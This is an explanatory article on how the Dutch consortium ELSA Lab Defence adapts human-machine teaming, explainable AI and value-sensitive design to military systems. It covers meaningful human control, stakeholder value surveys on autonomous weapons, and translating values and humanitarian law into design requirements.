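# Adapting human-machine teaming, explainable algorithms and value-sensitive design to military AI: autonomous robots and tools against cognitive warfare

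## The three design methods and why defence needs its own versions

Armed forces are acquiring artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from robots that navigate buildings on their own to software that classifies detected contacts as friendly or hostile. The designers of these systems have to settle which decisions stay with people, whether those people can understand the machine's output, and whose interests the design protects. Civilian engineers face the same problems in cars and hospitals, and three of their methods recur in work on military AI. Human-machine teaming treats people and machines as one group with a shared objective. Explainable algorithms are meant to provide usable reasons for their outputs. Value-sensitive design starts from the values of the people who use a technology or are affected by it, and builds those values into the technical requirements.

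ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research consortium, has been adapting all three design methods to military use since 2022. ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects. The lab does this work through case studies. *ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, a description by Mondai, the AI centre on the Delft university campus, gives two examples: semi-autonomous robots and AI-based methods against cognitive warfare.

### The methods in civilian use

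A tool does only what its user instructs. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the armed drones that the United States flew after 11 September 2001 as tools, because a remote operator controlled every action. A machine comes closer to being a teammate once it has some freedom to decide how it acts and works with people over a longer period towards a common goal. The designer of such a team decides who does each task and who takes it over when circumstances change.

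Their civilian example is the self-driving car on a motorway. The car and driver form a team, and the hard part is handing over control. If the software gives the driver full control in the middle of a difficult traffic situation, the driver lacks the time and overview to deal with it but still takes the blame for what follows. Researchers call a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", a scapegoat for faults in the system's design.

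A well-known example of why algorithms should be explainable comes from medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care had saved them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. A neural network predicted better, but nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it contained the same error or others like it, and the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) retells the episode and proposes models that keep the contribution of each factor open to inspection.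 The other common approach leaves an opaque model as it is and adds an explanation afterwards, which may not match what the model computes.

Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design from the 1990s onwards. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation repeatedly, using the findings of each to inform the others. In the conceptual investigation, they identify the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and work out which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, researchers ask and observe how these people understand the values and weigh them in practice. In the technical investigation, they examine which features of a design support a value and which hinder it.

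Such an inquiry can influence detailed engineering decisions. Researchers at Wageningen University, for example, are building a food-weighing tray that tracks how fast a person eats, using changes in weight and camera images. One doctoral student works on the engineering and another on the ethics, according to *Magazine ELSA Labs* (2024) from the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), a public-private partnership. The researchers identified privacy and consent as the main concerns, which directly affect whether to store the data locally, in the cloud or not at all.

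Calling these methods "civilian" is imprecise. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the programme that made "explainable AI" a common term in the 2010s, and aviation and the military shaped early research on people working with automation. But the standard procedures, especially those of value-sensitive design, assume conditions that are more common in hospitals than in war.

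### Meaningful human control

In defence, the three methods serve a further goal, called meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. States have never agreed on a definition, and van Diggelen and colleagues point out that a ban using the phrase could be interpreted in several ways.

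Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Both later appeared on the lab's list of participants. They set two conditions:

1. Tracking: the behaviour of the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. If a commander has reason to halt an operation when civilians appear, the system has to behave differently when civilians appear.
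2. Tracing: the outcome leads back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Having a human press the button is therefore not enough. An operator who approves a strike within seconds, without knowing what the machine has selected or why, may meet neither condition. Both conditions can also be met with nobody present at the moment of action, provided that the machine's behaviour still responds to human reasons and someone is accountable for the result.

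Van Diggelen and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which people must have enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make all moral decisions, and machines make none. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values such as life, safety, privacy or freedom. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made earlier. A guided torpedo does this when it hits its target, because the crew made the decision before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel instructed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between these cases and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

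That is a large concession, because the whole definition depends on the boundary. The two accounts also differ on whether a machine may weigh the danger to bystanders. Under tracking and tracing, it could in principle do so, as long as its weighing followed human reasons and a person was responsible for it. Under the stricter definition, this weighing is already a moral decision, so a person must do it.

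### Cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is hostile activity meant to change how a population or its leaders perceive, think and decide. *Countering cognitive warfare* (*NATO Review*, 2021) described the aim as changing both what people think and how they think and act. Including how people think and act is meant to distinguish the concept from information warfare, which works through the content people receive. Sceptics see propaganda and psychological operations under a new name, and the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A doctored video of soldiers committing an atrocity, which Van Diggelen and colleagues classify as information warfare, is false content, but it may also reduce the audience's trust in any footage at all.

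The lab's terminology also varies. Its second case study is described in some places as work against cognitive warfare and in NL AIC's magazine as work on "countering disinformation". The choice of term affects the design. A tool against disinformation looks for false or deceptive content, while one against cognitive warfare in the full sense would have to detect changes in how people think, which means observing the public as well as the adversary. The word "warfare" adds another difficulty, since much of the activity takes place in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply.

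### What a military setting changes

It is not obvious that defence needs separate methods. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) states that AI for defence falls under the same principles as civilian AI, with a special focus on some defence-related aspects, and notes that ethical analysis of the field has so far relied mainly on the civilian approach. Van Diggelen and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers in healthcare and the car industry also face conflicting values, uncertainty and shifting public opinion, and they expect some of their own results to apply in those fields. The case for separate versions therefore depends less on the principles than on the conditions under which designers apply them, six of which are different in defence.

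- An adversary studies the system and adapts to it. Opponents also exploit an army's own moral standards, for instance by using human shields or hiding weapons in hospitals, so that any fixed rule in a machine gives them something to play against.
- Secrecy restricts what designers can disclose. The explanation or test result that would let a citizen judge a system might also help an enemy defeat it.
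- The civilians most at risk often live in the area of operations, on the other side of a front line or in a country that nobody has yet thought of. Value-sensitive design tells the designer to consult them, and the designer usually cannot.
- Many people share each decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that counts 24 stages between the political choice to go to war and the execution of an attack, which makes it hard, and sometimes impossible, to pin moral responsibility on one person.
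- Mistakes can kill, and not only when the machine carries a weapon. Software that merely labels a contact as hostile may lead somebody further down the chain to open fire.
- International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) notes that proportionality, distinction and military necessity have no direct non-military equivalent.

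Some of the values are already written into law, but Van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that this makes the designer's work easier. They retell a US colonel's account from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families or people held by the Taliban are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and target the fighters, or withdraw and give up the place. Each option distributes the danger differently between the soldiers, anyone inside and the people the Taliban will threaten later. In the paper's view, the principles of distinction and proportionality offer little guidance here, and a small change in the circumstances could reverse the moral assessment. A designer who wrote both principles into a specification would still not have specified what the machine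 or its operator should do.

### How ELSA Lab Defence arose

The lab came out of a funding call on "human-centred AI for an inclusive society", which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) and the Netherlands AI Coalition launched as part of the national research agenda. At the end of January 2022, NWO selected five projects, which together received over €10.9 million according to the Asser Institute (2022), a centre for international law in The Hague. Leiden University (2022) reported that each project received €2.1 million. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, leads the defence project. The award went to TNO researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen, first author of the work on human control discussed above.

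NL AIC named the other partners in its announcement of the award: Delft University of Technology, Leiden University, the Asser Institute, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, the Netherlands Defence Academy, the Ministry of Defence, the think tank HCSS and the security network HSD. HCSS says the consortium also cooperates with NATO. Delft provides the ethicists, Leiden and the Asser Institute provide the lawyers, and TNO and the Defence Academy provide most of the technical knowledge.

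The lab has three aims. It monitors technological, military and societal developments that could change attitudes to military AI. It studies how the public and defence personnel perceive such systems, and how those perceptions vary with time and context. It also develops a methodology, which draws on the three design methods, for analysing, designing and evaluating the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The core question behind these aims, according to NL AIC's *The Defence ELSA Lab* (2022), is how the Ministry of Defence can keep up with its rivals and lead in new military technology without giving up ethical, legal and social values. If the armed forces don't know which systems are acceptable, and when, they may use AI too widely or avoid it out of ignorance or fear.

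The lab is eventually meant to become an independent advisory body. Its independence will need some care, because the Ministry of Defence was one of the five ministries that initiated the funding call, has a seat in the consortium, and would be the natural recipient of the advice. ELSA Labs are also supposed to involve the general public alongside government, business and research institutes. No citizens' organisation was among the partners at the time of the award, but the lab has since brought people from civil society into its workshops.

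Ivana Akrum, a TNO researcher in the lab, listed three use cases in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023): early warning systems for countering cognitive warfare, non-lethal autonomous robots, and decision-support systems. By studying only non-lethal robots, the researchers avoid the most contested machines, but they cannot learn from the robot case how well the methods work when the robot carries the weapon.

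The partners give different start dates for the project. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* dates it from 2022 to 2027 but calls it a four-year project. Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives June 2023 as the start, which cannot be right for the whole consortium. Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched* reports a kick-off in September of the year of the award, and the lab held a workshop in February 2023 at REAIM, an international summit on military AI in The Hague. Perhaps Asser's own share of the work began in June 2023, though the institute does not say so.

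### What the lab had published by 2026

By the summer of 2026 the lab had produced several parts of a methodology, but apparently not a complete one. Akrum recalls that at the first national congress of ELSA Labs, in December 2022, nobody seemed to know what an "ELSA methodology" would look like. Her first draft, of May 2023, was by her account far from complete. It is a cycle: identify the values, turn them into norms and then into design requirements, evaluate the design, revise it, build and deploy it, and check periodically whether the values have changed.

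Two papers followed, one on design methodologies for military AI, which the lab labelled "Version 1.1", and one on introducing an autonomous military device in line with international humanitarian law. In a 2024 interview for the NL AIC magazine, Akrum and her colleague Marlijn Heijnen said they were still examining whether team design patterns, reusable schemes for dividing tasks between people and machines, are useful for military problems, and that they hoped to deliver validated patterns. Heijnen, Tjeerd Schoonderwoerd, Mark Neerincx and others also contributed a method for governing a system through its whole life cycle to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024). Mondai's *Designing and Developing Ethically Aligned Defence AI* (2026) includes the programme for a conference that the lab organised in Delft, with talks on a risk dashboard built around values, responsible AI for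 cognitive warfare, and detecting bots without infringing people's rights.

Some of this incompleteness is deliberate. The lab ruled out standardised answers from the start, arguing that the ethical, legal and societal aspects depend heavily on context and that the technology keeps changing. It promised tailored advice instead. Tailored advice still needs a procedure that people other than its inventors can follow, and the legal researchers seem closest to having one. Jonathan Kwik and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute have developed a Compliance Risk Framework and Toolkit for evaluating whether a military AI system is legally acceptable. It sets out how the variables relate, including which combinations are dangerous and which variables trade off. One variable is the delay before users can notice a system's impact. The Asser Institute (2026) still listed the toolkit as forthcoming on 1 July.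 In slides from the same month, Kwik (2026) planned an open-access launch for the last quarter of the year and asked his audience whether a defence ministry might want to use it.

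## Describing the operation and collecting the values at stake

Akrum's draft cycle for the lab begins by identifying the values at stake, but people can't say much about those values until they know which operation they are discussing. Almost everyone favours safety and human control in the abstract. It is harder to say whether a drone should wait for permission before it fires, because that depends on who is nearby, how certain the identification is and how long the permission takes. Designers therefore start by describing the operation. They trace its decisions, mark where values conflict, and then ask people what matters to them at those points.

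### Writing a scenario and tracing its decisions

A scenario is a short, realistic account of one operation, covering the task, the surroundings, the people and machines, and something that goes wrong. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) describes a convoy taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed autonomous drone overhead. Three miles from the camp, the drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed from behind a mountain range. The vehicle holds four people with large objects shaped like weapons, and the drone identifies the driver as a known member of an insurgent group. The drone attacks, killing all four people and five children who were playing near the road.

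That scenario was used in an experiment, so it needed a single ending. A designer would go back to the moment before the attack and add what-if branches, changing one circumstance at a time and asking whether a responsible commander would still attack. For example, the drone might detect the children, it might recognise the driver but none of the passengers, or the radio link might fail just as the vehicle appears.

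Van Diggelen and colleagues list circumstances that affect the moral assessment of a military action: the adversary's tactics, uncertainty about the surroundings, the presence of civilians, whether the action is defensive or offensive, whether it is lethal, whether the target is a person or an object, and public opinion. Each can supply a branch, and the branches soon raise engineering questions. For example, if the commander would hold fire on learning about the children, it matters whether the drone's sensors can pick out a child beside a road.

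The designer then works out who decides what, and when. Some writers compare the 24 stages of decision mentioned earlier to an iceberg because only the last few are visible. In the Mosul scenario, somebody must already have decided to arm the drone, to list the driver as an insurgent, to accept a certain error rate in recognising him and to send the convoy down that road. For each decision, the designer records who makes it, what that person knows at the time, how long they have to decide and who can still reverse it. Van Diggelen and colleagues also count not acting, or delegating to someone else, as a moral decision, so the designer records these too.

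Merel Ekelhof, who has studied military targeting, shows that analysing only the last stage of an operation would miss a lot. An F-16 pilot relies on superiors to have checked that the target is lawful, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on the guidance system to take it to the target, although from the cockpit the pilot seems to make the decision. A robot that searches a building, or software that flags a propaganda campaign, will have a different chain of people and systems, so the designer has to map it anew.

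Values conflict at some points in the chain. Waiting for a better view of the vehicle protects people near the road but increases the danger to the convoy. Facial recognition may prevent a mistaken attack, but it requires collecting and storing images of people's faces. The designer marks these points and notes the time available at each. Decisions made well in advance allow more time to think but rest on less information about the actual situation than decisions made on the spot.

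### Why the discussion comes before the design

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, a researcher at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, argues that moral deliberation should start before engineers design a weapon, because technical choices already involve moral ones. One of her examples is the safety mechanism on a firearm. Some weapons have a separate lever that the user must move before firing. Others build the mechanism into the trigger, which still helps prevent accidental shots but removes the delay. The trigger design may be safer for the user but less safe for the person they are aiming at.

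Designers of an autonomous weapon make similar choices when they set the number and type of sensors, the battery life and the thresholds in the software. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer threats, and a false alarm on a battlefield may mean that a civilian has been mistaken for a threat. Boshuijzen-van Burken therefore criticises the idea that a weapon becomes ethical once programmers add the laws of war to it. The definition of the system also matters, because a team that concludes early on that its product doesn't count as autonomous may leave out people it would otherwise have consulted.

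She also has a political reason. Armed forces in a democracy use weapons on behalf of citizens and recruit from among them. As she told UNSW (2023), soldiers don't want to work for an organisation whose technology might harm them or do excessive harm to others.

Civilian engineering shows why designers should consider overlooked groups, including people who may never use the product. Electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians may not hear them coming, so governments have required artificial engine sounds. Zoom's virtual backgrounds were meant to let users hide a room that might reveal how well off they are, but the software had trouble separating darker-skinned faces from the background and sometimes hid the whole person. In both cases, the people affected could notice the fault and complain to someone with the power to correct it. People in a weapon's target area rarely can, which strengthens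 the case for considering them early.

There is little direct evidence that early deliberation produces a better weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken reviewed the literature and found no published account of an autonomous system whose designers had carried out the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations in full. Most researchers had stopped before the technical investigation. She establishes that engineers make moral choices early, but whether consultation improves those choices is still unknown.

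### Ways of asking people about their values

The method of asking people about their values affects their answers. Survey respondents who rate values one at a time can call all of them important without giving anything up. Economists call the resulting exaggeration hypothetical bias. Other methods reduce it but have their own weaknesses.

| Method | What it captures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
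| Interview | A person's reasons in detail, including values the researcher had not thought of | How common those reasons are |
| Workshop or expert panel | Disagreements, and what lies behind them | The views of anyone who is not in the room, and sometimes of those who are reluctant to contradict a superior |
| Immersion in a scenario | How people decide with little time and incomplete information | Other situations, and large numbers of people |
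| Survey | The spread of opinion across a large group | What people would give up for a value they rate highly |
| Participatory value evaluation | Choices between values when respondents cannot have everything | Options that the researchers left out |

Van Diggelen and colleagues favour immersing stakeholders in a morally sensitive task and using their reactions to identify the relevant values. The two case studies described later use workshops, with soldiers for the search robots and experts for the work on manipulation. Larger studies of values in autonomous weapons have used other methods.

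### Reactions to the Mosul scenario

Verdiesen and colleagues tested the Mosul scenario on two groups. Each respondent read one of three versions: a human operated the drone, the drone was autonomous, or the autonomous drone also weighed the pros and cons of several options before choosing to attack. Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), for example that the drone's actions respected human dignity or that they were worrying.

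The defence group consisted of 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 military and 90 civilian. The researchers sent the questionnaire to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on to others. They recruited the civilian group of 294 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The table gives the average scores for four of the nine statements, with both autonomous versions in one column.

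| Statement about the drone | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Civilians: human-operated | Civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| Its actions are worrying | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| It can be trusted in future | 41 | 30 | 43 | 40–42 |
| It is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

Both groups found the autonomous drone more worrying than the human-operated one. The defence staff also rated it lower on dignity and trust, while the civilians made little distinction between the two. The civilians blamed the autonomous drone far more, whereas the defence staff blamed it slightly less. The blame scores are hard to interpret because the statement was that "the drone" was to blame, and someone reading about a human-operated drone might have been thinking of the operator. The dignity scores are low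 in every version, perhaps because five children die in all of them.

Verdiesen and colleagues call the work exploratory. Neither sample was representative, so soldiers and the public can't be compared directly. They also concede that anxiety is an emotion rather than a moral value. Boshuijzen-van Burken adds that a car speeding out from behind a mountain range may remind a soldier of real danger on a mission abroad, while a civilian at home sees only a distant scene. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the choice of story.

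Verdiesen and Dignum later tried deliberation with experts instead. They invited 33 people from defence, research, policy, industry and a campaigning organisation. Fourteen took part, and twelve gave usable answers. The experts considered a scenario in which an armed autonomous system is protecting soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road, and it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The system could warn the soldiers, ask permission to attack, or attack on its own. The experts could also answer that none of these was acceptable. They ranked the options, noted which values each promoted or threatened, discussed the values online and then ranked the options again.

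A simple warning came first in both rankings, followed by the options that required permission, and "none of the options" came last. Only the two options in which the machine attacked without asking swapped places. After the discussion, the experts preferred the one in which it had first identified the people behind the rock by facial recognition, with 99% confidence. One swap among twelve people, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that deliberation changes minds.

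The conversation was more useful. An expert in computer vision thought 99% was too uncertain, whereas military participants took the figure as a sign of greater reliability. A questionnaire alone would not have revealed that two people can rank an option in the same place but understand it quite differently.

### Designing a weapon on a budget

A participatory value evaluation puts members of the public in the position of a decision-maker. Respondents see the options and their consequences, choose within a fixed limit, and explain their choices in writing. The Dutch government has used the method to consult citizens on policies including COVID-19 measures. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply it to military technology. Between March and May 2023, they surveyed 1,980 Australians from an online panel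 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education.

Engineers, legal and ethical scholars and representatives of non-governmental organisations had helped prepare the survey in an anonymous online session. They proposed two systems, an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs, and suggested values and features for each. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) report in *Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* that the session showed a general concern for the environment and for geopolitical and economic stability. This may be why the drone's proposed features included a clasp for spreading seeds, which a weapons engineer might not have thought of.

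The researchers consulted subject experts to set a price for every feature. The budget covered about a quarter of the features on offer.

The basic submarine detonated a mine by itself when it was 99% sure that it had found one. Respondents used sliders to buy more human control, better sonar, more components from Australia and its allies, or extra batteries. They increased human control least often. Thirty-one per cent left the submarine fully autonomous, while 22% declined to improve the sonar and 24% declined to buy more local components. Most respondents (61%) chose the smallest increase in human control, which still let the submarine act alone when it was 99% certain but required permission when it was less certain. Another 6% wanted it always to ask, and 1% also wanted hourly monitoring.

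The researchers also used statistics to group people who made similar choices. The largest group, 69% of respondents, improved everything moderately. Another 15% spent heavily on batteries and hardly anything on human control, and 8% concentrated on human control. The remaining 9% bought almost nothing, possibly because they had trouble with the sliders or didn't take the survey seriously.

For the drone, which hit the intended target in 98% of cases, respondents picked from seven features:

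- video recordings of bombings (40%)
- an emergency communication system (39%)
- extra battery power (32%)
- human-assisted decision-making (28%)
- a geographical restriction (26%)
- the clasp for spreading seeds (18%)
- a mode for flying in swarms (10%)

Respondents bought just under two features each on average, so they chose human assistance about as often as they would have if they had picked features at random. But nobody chose it in a group that made up 58% of the sample, while almost everybody did in another group that made up 19%.

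Of the respondents who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23% chose human assistance for the drone. Respondents often explained that a submarine works far from people, whereas a drone carries bombs over places where people live. One wanted to be sure that the supposed attacker "isn't a party boat or something". Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages for the two systems, because the tasks also differed in format and in the values offered.

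The written explanations may be the most valuable part of the study for a designer. Two researchers read the first 300 and agreed on a set of categories, which they applied to the answers of 700 participants. The experts had included video recording for accountability and accuracy, but comparatively few of the people who chose it mentioned accountability. Many wanted to verify what the drone had hit, settle disputes or improve the system. The researchers had also treated human control as valuable in itself, while respondents mostly wanted it to prevent mistakes or to ensure that someone would answer for them. These reasons matter for the design because a better sensor might satisfy someone who fears mistakes but not someone who wants a person to be responsible.

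The study also shows how much the wording of a direct question affects the answers. Before the design tasks, 54% of respondents said that they supported technology that could detect and strike a target autonomously. Another 25% objected unless the technology was better than humans at the task, and only 8% objected even if it was. The rest didn't know. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues combine the two groups of objectors and describe a third of respondents as opposed, which is misleading because someone in the 25% might accept a weapon after seeing convincing test results.

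The budget improves on a survey in which respondents can rate everything as important, but its results depend on the prices. If human control had cost half as much, more people would presumably have bought it. The respondents also had to take the figures of 98% and 99% as given, and Verdiesen and Dignum's experts could not agree on what such a figure meant.

### Objections to the method

Counting the values people hold does not show which of them are right. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argue that value-sensitive design needs explicit ethical commitments, because without them designers cannot tell a moral value from a preference, and a majority may get what it wants at the expense of a minority. In the Australian figures, for example, 31% left the submarine fully autonomous, but a designer cannot infer from this how much protection a diver near a mine deserves.

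One answer is to settle some commitments beforehand. Steven Umbrello and colleagues, for example, define an ethical autonomous weapon as one that operates within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Stakeholders therefore don't decide whether the weapon may attack civilians. This works as a minimum, but the law can leave several options open, as it did on the Afghan rooftop described earlier. Stakeholders can tell the designer what they would lose under each option, but the designer still needs an argument for choosing one.

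It also matters whose values the designer collects. Umbrello has suggested including mainly military stakeholders. Soldiers should be heard because they understand the operation and may die in it, but they also have a personal interest whenever their own safety conflicts with that of strangers. Verdiesen and colleagues drew their samples from north-western Europe and the United States, so they did not hear from people living near the road to Mosul. The Australians were designing a drone that would bomb other people.

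Designers who cannot consult people living where the bombs would fall can look for substitutes, such as aid workers, refugees or people who have lived through a similar war. Non-governmental organisations helped to prepare the Australian survey, and some respondents worried about bystanders. Substitutes can alert a designer to a danger, but they are less reliable on how the absent people would weigh it, since even within one survey the answers reflected local circumstances. Many Australians, for example, wanted local components because they live on a remote island continent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the study in allied countries, though this would still not reach people in the places being bombed. Where nobody from such a place can take part, the designer should treat any claim about their values as an assumption and should not let it weaken their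 legal protection.

Secrecy narrows the group further, because designers can't show a classified weapon to the public. They can discuss a hypothetical system instead, or hold separate meetings to keep classified information from passing between groups. Both are practical, and the Australian survey shows that people will engage seriously with a simplified design. But approval of a hypothetical drone doesn't automatically carry over to the real one. Someone with a security clearance would have to compare the two and check that the differences don't matter. Slow military procurement makes this harder, because the people who did the first consultation may have changed jobs before a second one is due.

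The remaining objection is that consultation may lend legitimacy to a weapon that the armed forces have already decided to buy. UNSW's *Value-Sensitive Design*, a page that advertises the university's services, gives some grounds for suspicion. The benefits it lists include a better match with society's values, "limiting negative PR", and experience in positively managing media coverage of particular technologies. The Australian government funded the 2024 study through a defence research centre, and one respondent dismissed the survey as an attempt to confirm what the researchers already believed. Government funding doesn't make the results false, but it is a more serious concern that the design tasks let people improve the drone but not reject it.

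Advocates can fairly reply that consultation is worthwhile even after the decision to buy, if it leads to a safer design, and that the researchers did ask about opposition in a separate question. Still, the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if designers consulted people before the decision, included refusal among the options, and published which features they had changed as a result. Verdiesen and Dignum's experts had refusal as an option and ranked it last, but most of them worked on autonomous weapons or in a closely related field, so their ranking is a poor guide to how the public would rank it.

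## Turning values and law into requirements and limits of use

To design for a value such as privacy, engineers need specific requirements, such as how high a drone should fly and how long it may keep its footage. In the draft method that she wrote up for 4TU.Ethics and Technology, Akrum uses a values hierarchy, which turns each value into norms, or rules of conduct, and each norm into design requirements. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft, developed the scheme for engineering in general. Each level makes the one above it more specific and gives the reason for the one below. Designers can read upwards to find requirements that have no moral purpose because no norm supports them, and downwards to find values that have no requirements and so are missing from the design.

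### From privacy to a minimum altitude

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone that is surveying an area at low altitude, as the operation plan specifies, when civilians turn up. Flying low allows a thorough inspection but gives the civilians less privacy than flying higher would. In one version of the example, a person decides this before take-off by prohibiting low flight over civilians. The drone's software needs a more exact limit than "low", so the table continues the example with invented figures.

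| Step | Wording | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy of the people who live in the area | Whether privacy covers being watched as well as being recorded |
| Norm | Do not observe residents more closely than the task needs | What the task is and how much detail it needs |
| Requirement | With a civilian less than 100 metres away along the ground, the drone stays at 80 metres or higher | The height, the distance, and how certain the software must be that somebody is a civilian |
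| Exception | The mission commander, whose name appears in the mission order, may lift the limit for one building and ten minutes on specific evidence of explosives | Who may grant it, on what grounds and for how long |
| Test | In 100 flights over actors, the drone never goes below the limit without a logged permission | How many failures are too many |

The 80-metre height is based partly on optics. With a fixed lens pointing straight down, the width of ground covered by each pixel is proportional to the drone's height. Suppose that viewers can recognise an individual when a pixel covers 1 centimetre or less, and can pick out a rifle when it covers 3 centimetres or less. If a pixel covers 1 centimetre at 50 metres, it covers 3 centimetres at 150 metres. Between those heights, viewers can find armed people without being able to identify residents. Choosing 80 metres within that range is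 a judgement, since a lower height would help the search but give residents less protection. If the task were to find a thin wire, there might be no height that allowed the search and also protected residents' identities, so the exception decides in advance which takes priority.

Even the test involves a judgement about what failure rate is acceptable, because a hundred flights without a breach are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

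Altitude is also only a proxy for what the norm covers. With a zoom lens, the drone could meet the requirement by staying at 80 metres and still film inside somebody's home. A limit on image detail would follow the norm more closely. The requirement also depends on the drone detecting civilians, so it doesn't protect anyone the software misses. A fixed minimum of 80 metres over any inhabited area would protect them, but the drone would search less effectively.

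Another team could reasonably arrive at different figures. Akrum argues that there is no single correct way to get from a value to a requirement, and that designers should therefore document and justify their choices so that others can review how they took the values into account. For the altitude limit, the record would include the camera trials, the officer who argued for flying lower and the person who made the final choice. An engineer who fits a sharper camera two years later could then see that the 80 metres depended on the old one, whereas without the record the figure would look like a technical constant.

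Akrum also asks designers to consider "soft" impacts, which are qualitative and harder to trace to a direct cause. For example, the sound of a drone may frighten residents even when it flies too high to recognise them, and an altitude limit based on image detail would not account for that fear.

### Duties that designers may not trade away

A commander may give up some privacy for a better search, within the legal limits on surveillance, which matter especially when armed forces monitor social media. The duties of distinction and proportionality cannot be traded away like this. Suppose a procurement team scores competing weapons on speed, range, price and ability to tell civilians from combatants, and adds up the points. A fast, cheap weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants might get the highest score. To prevent this, the team has to treat the legal duty as a constraint, first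 discarding every design that cannot meet it in its intended use and then comparing only the remaining designs on their other merits.

Proportionality is easy to misunderstand because it involves weighing, but the law allows only civilian harm and military advantage to be weighed. The weapon's price and the operator's convenience do not count, and a commander who finds the harm excessive may not attack, whatever the system's other strengths. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper intended mainly for EU defence ministries, criticises published lists of AI values for omitting proportionality, along with effectiveness, self-protection and peacekeeping. The lists do omit it, but placing proportionality next to effectiveness encourages designers to trade one against the other.

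Constraints also need to be translated into requirements. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. For a classifier with the labels "combatant", "civilian" and "unknown", this could become a testable requirement that the system treat "unknown" exactly as it treats "civilian". No similar rule would settle the case of the Afghan rooftop, so the requirements there would have to concern the information and time that the commander gets.

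Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) write in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that these reviews typically come late in the acquisition process, which leaves no room for repeated redesign. They want the reviews to begin during early design. Once a weapon is ready to buy, a reviewer can still reject it or restrict its use, but replacing an inadequate sensor is likely to be expensive.

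The words "some or all" allow the review to approve a weapon with limits of use. For example, a weapon may be lawful at sea but unlawful in a town. Designers need a way to write these limits down.

### The conditions in which a system may operate

Developers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the car, such as a dry motorway in daylight. Similarly, a moral operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system, as designed, behaves in a morally acceptable way.

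Goalkeeper, a naval gun made by Thales to shoot down missiles, can fire autonomously. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use that mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and the targets are easy to identify. These conditions reduce the moral danger of harming civilians, because there are few bystanders in open water and hardly anything civilian flies at a ship like an anti-ship missile. The crew can check both conditions, since it knows where the ship is and its radar measures how fast an object is approaching. In a harbour, the same gun with the same software would be outside the domain in which it may fire autonomously.

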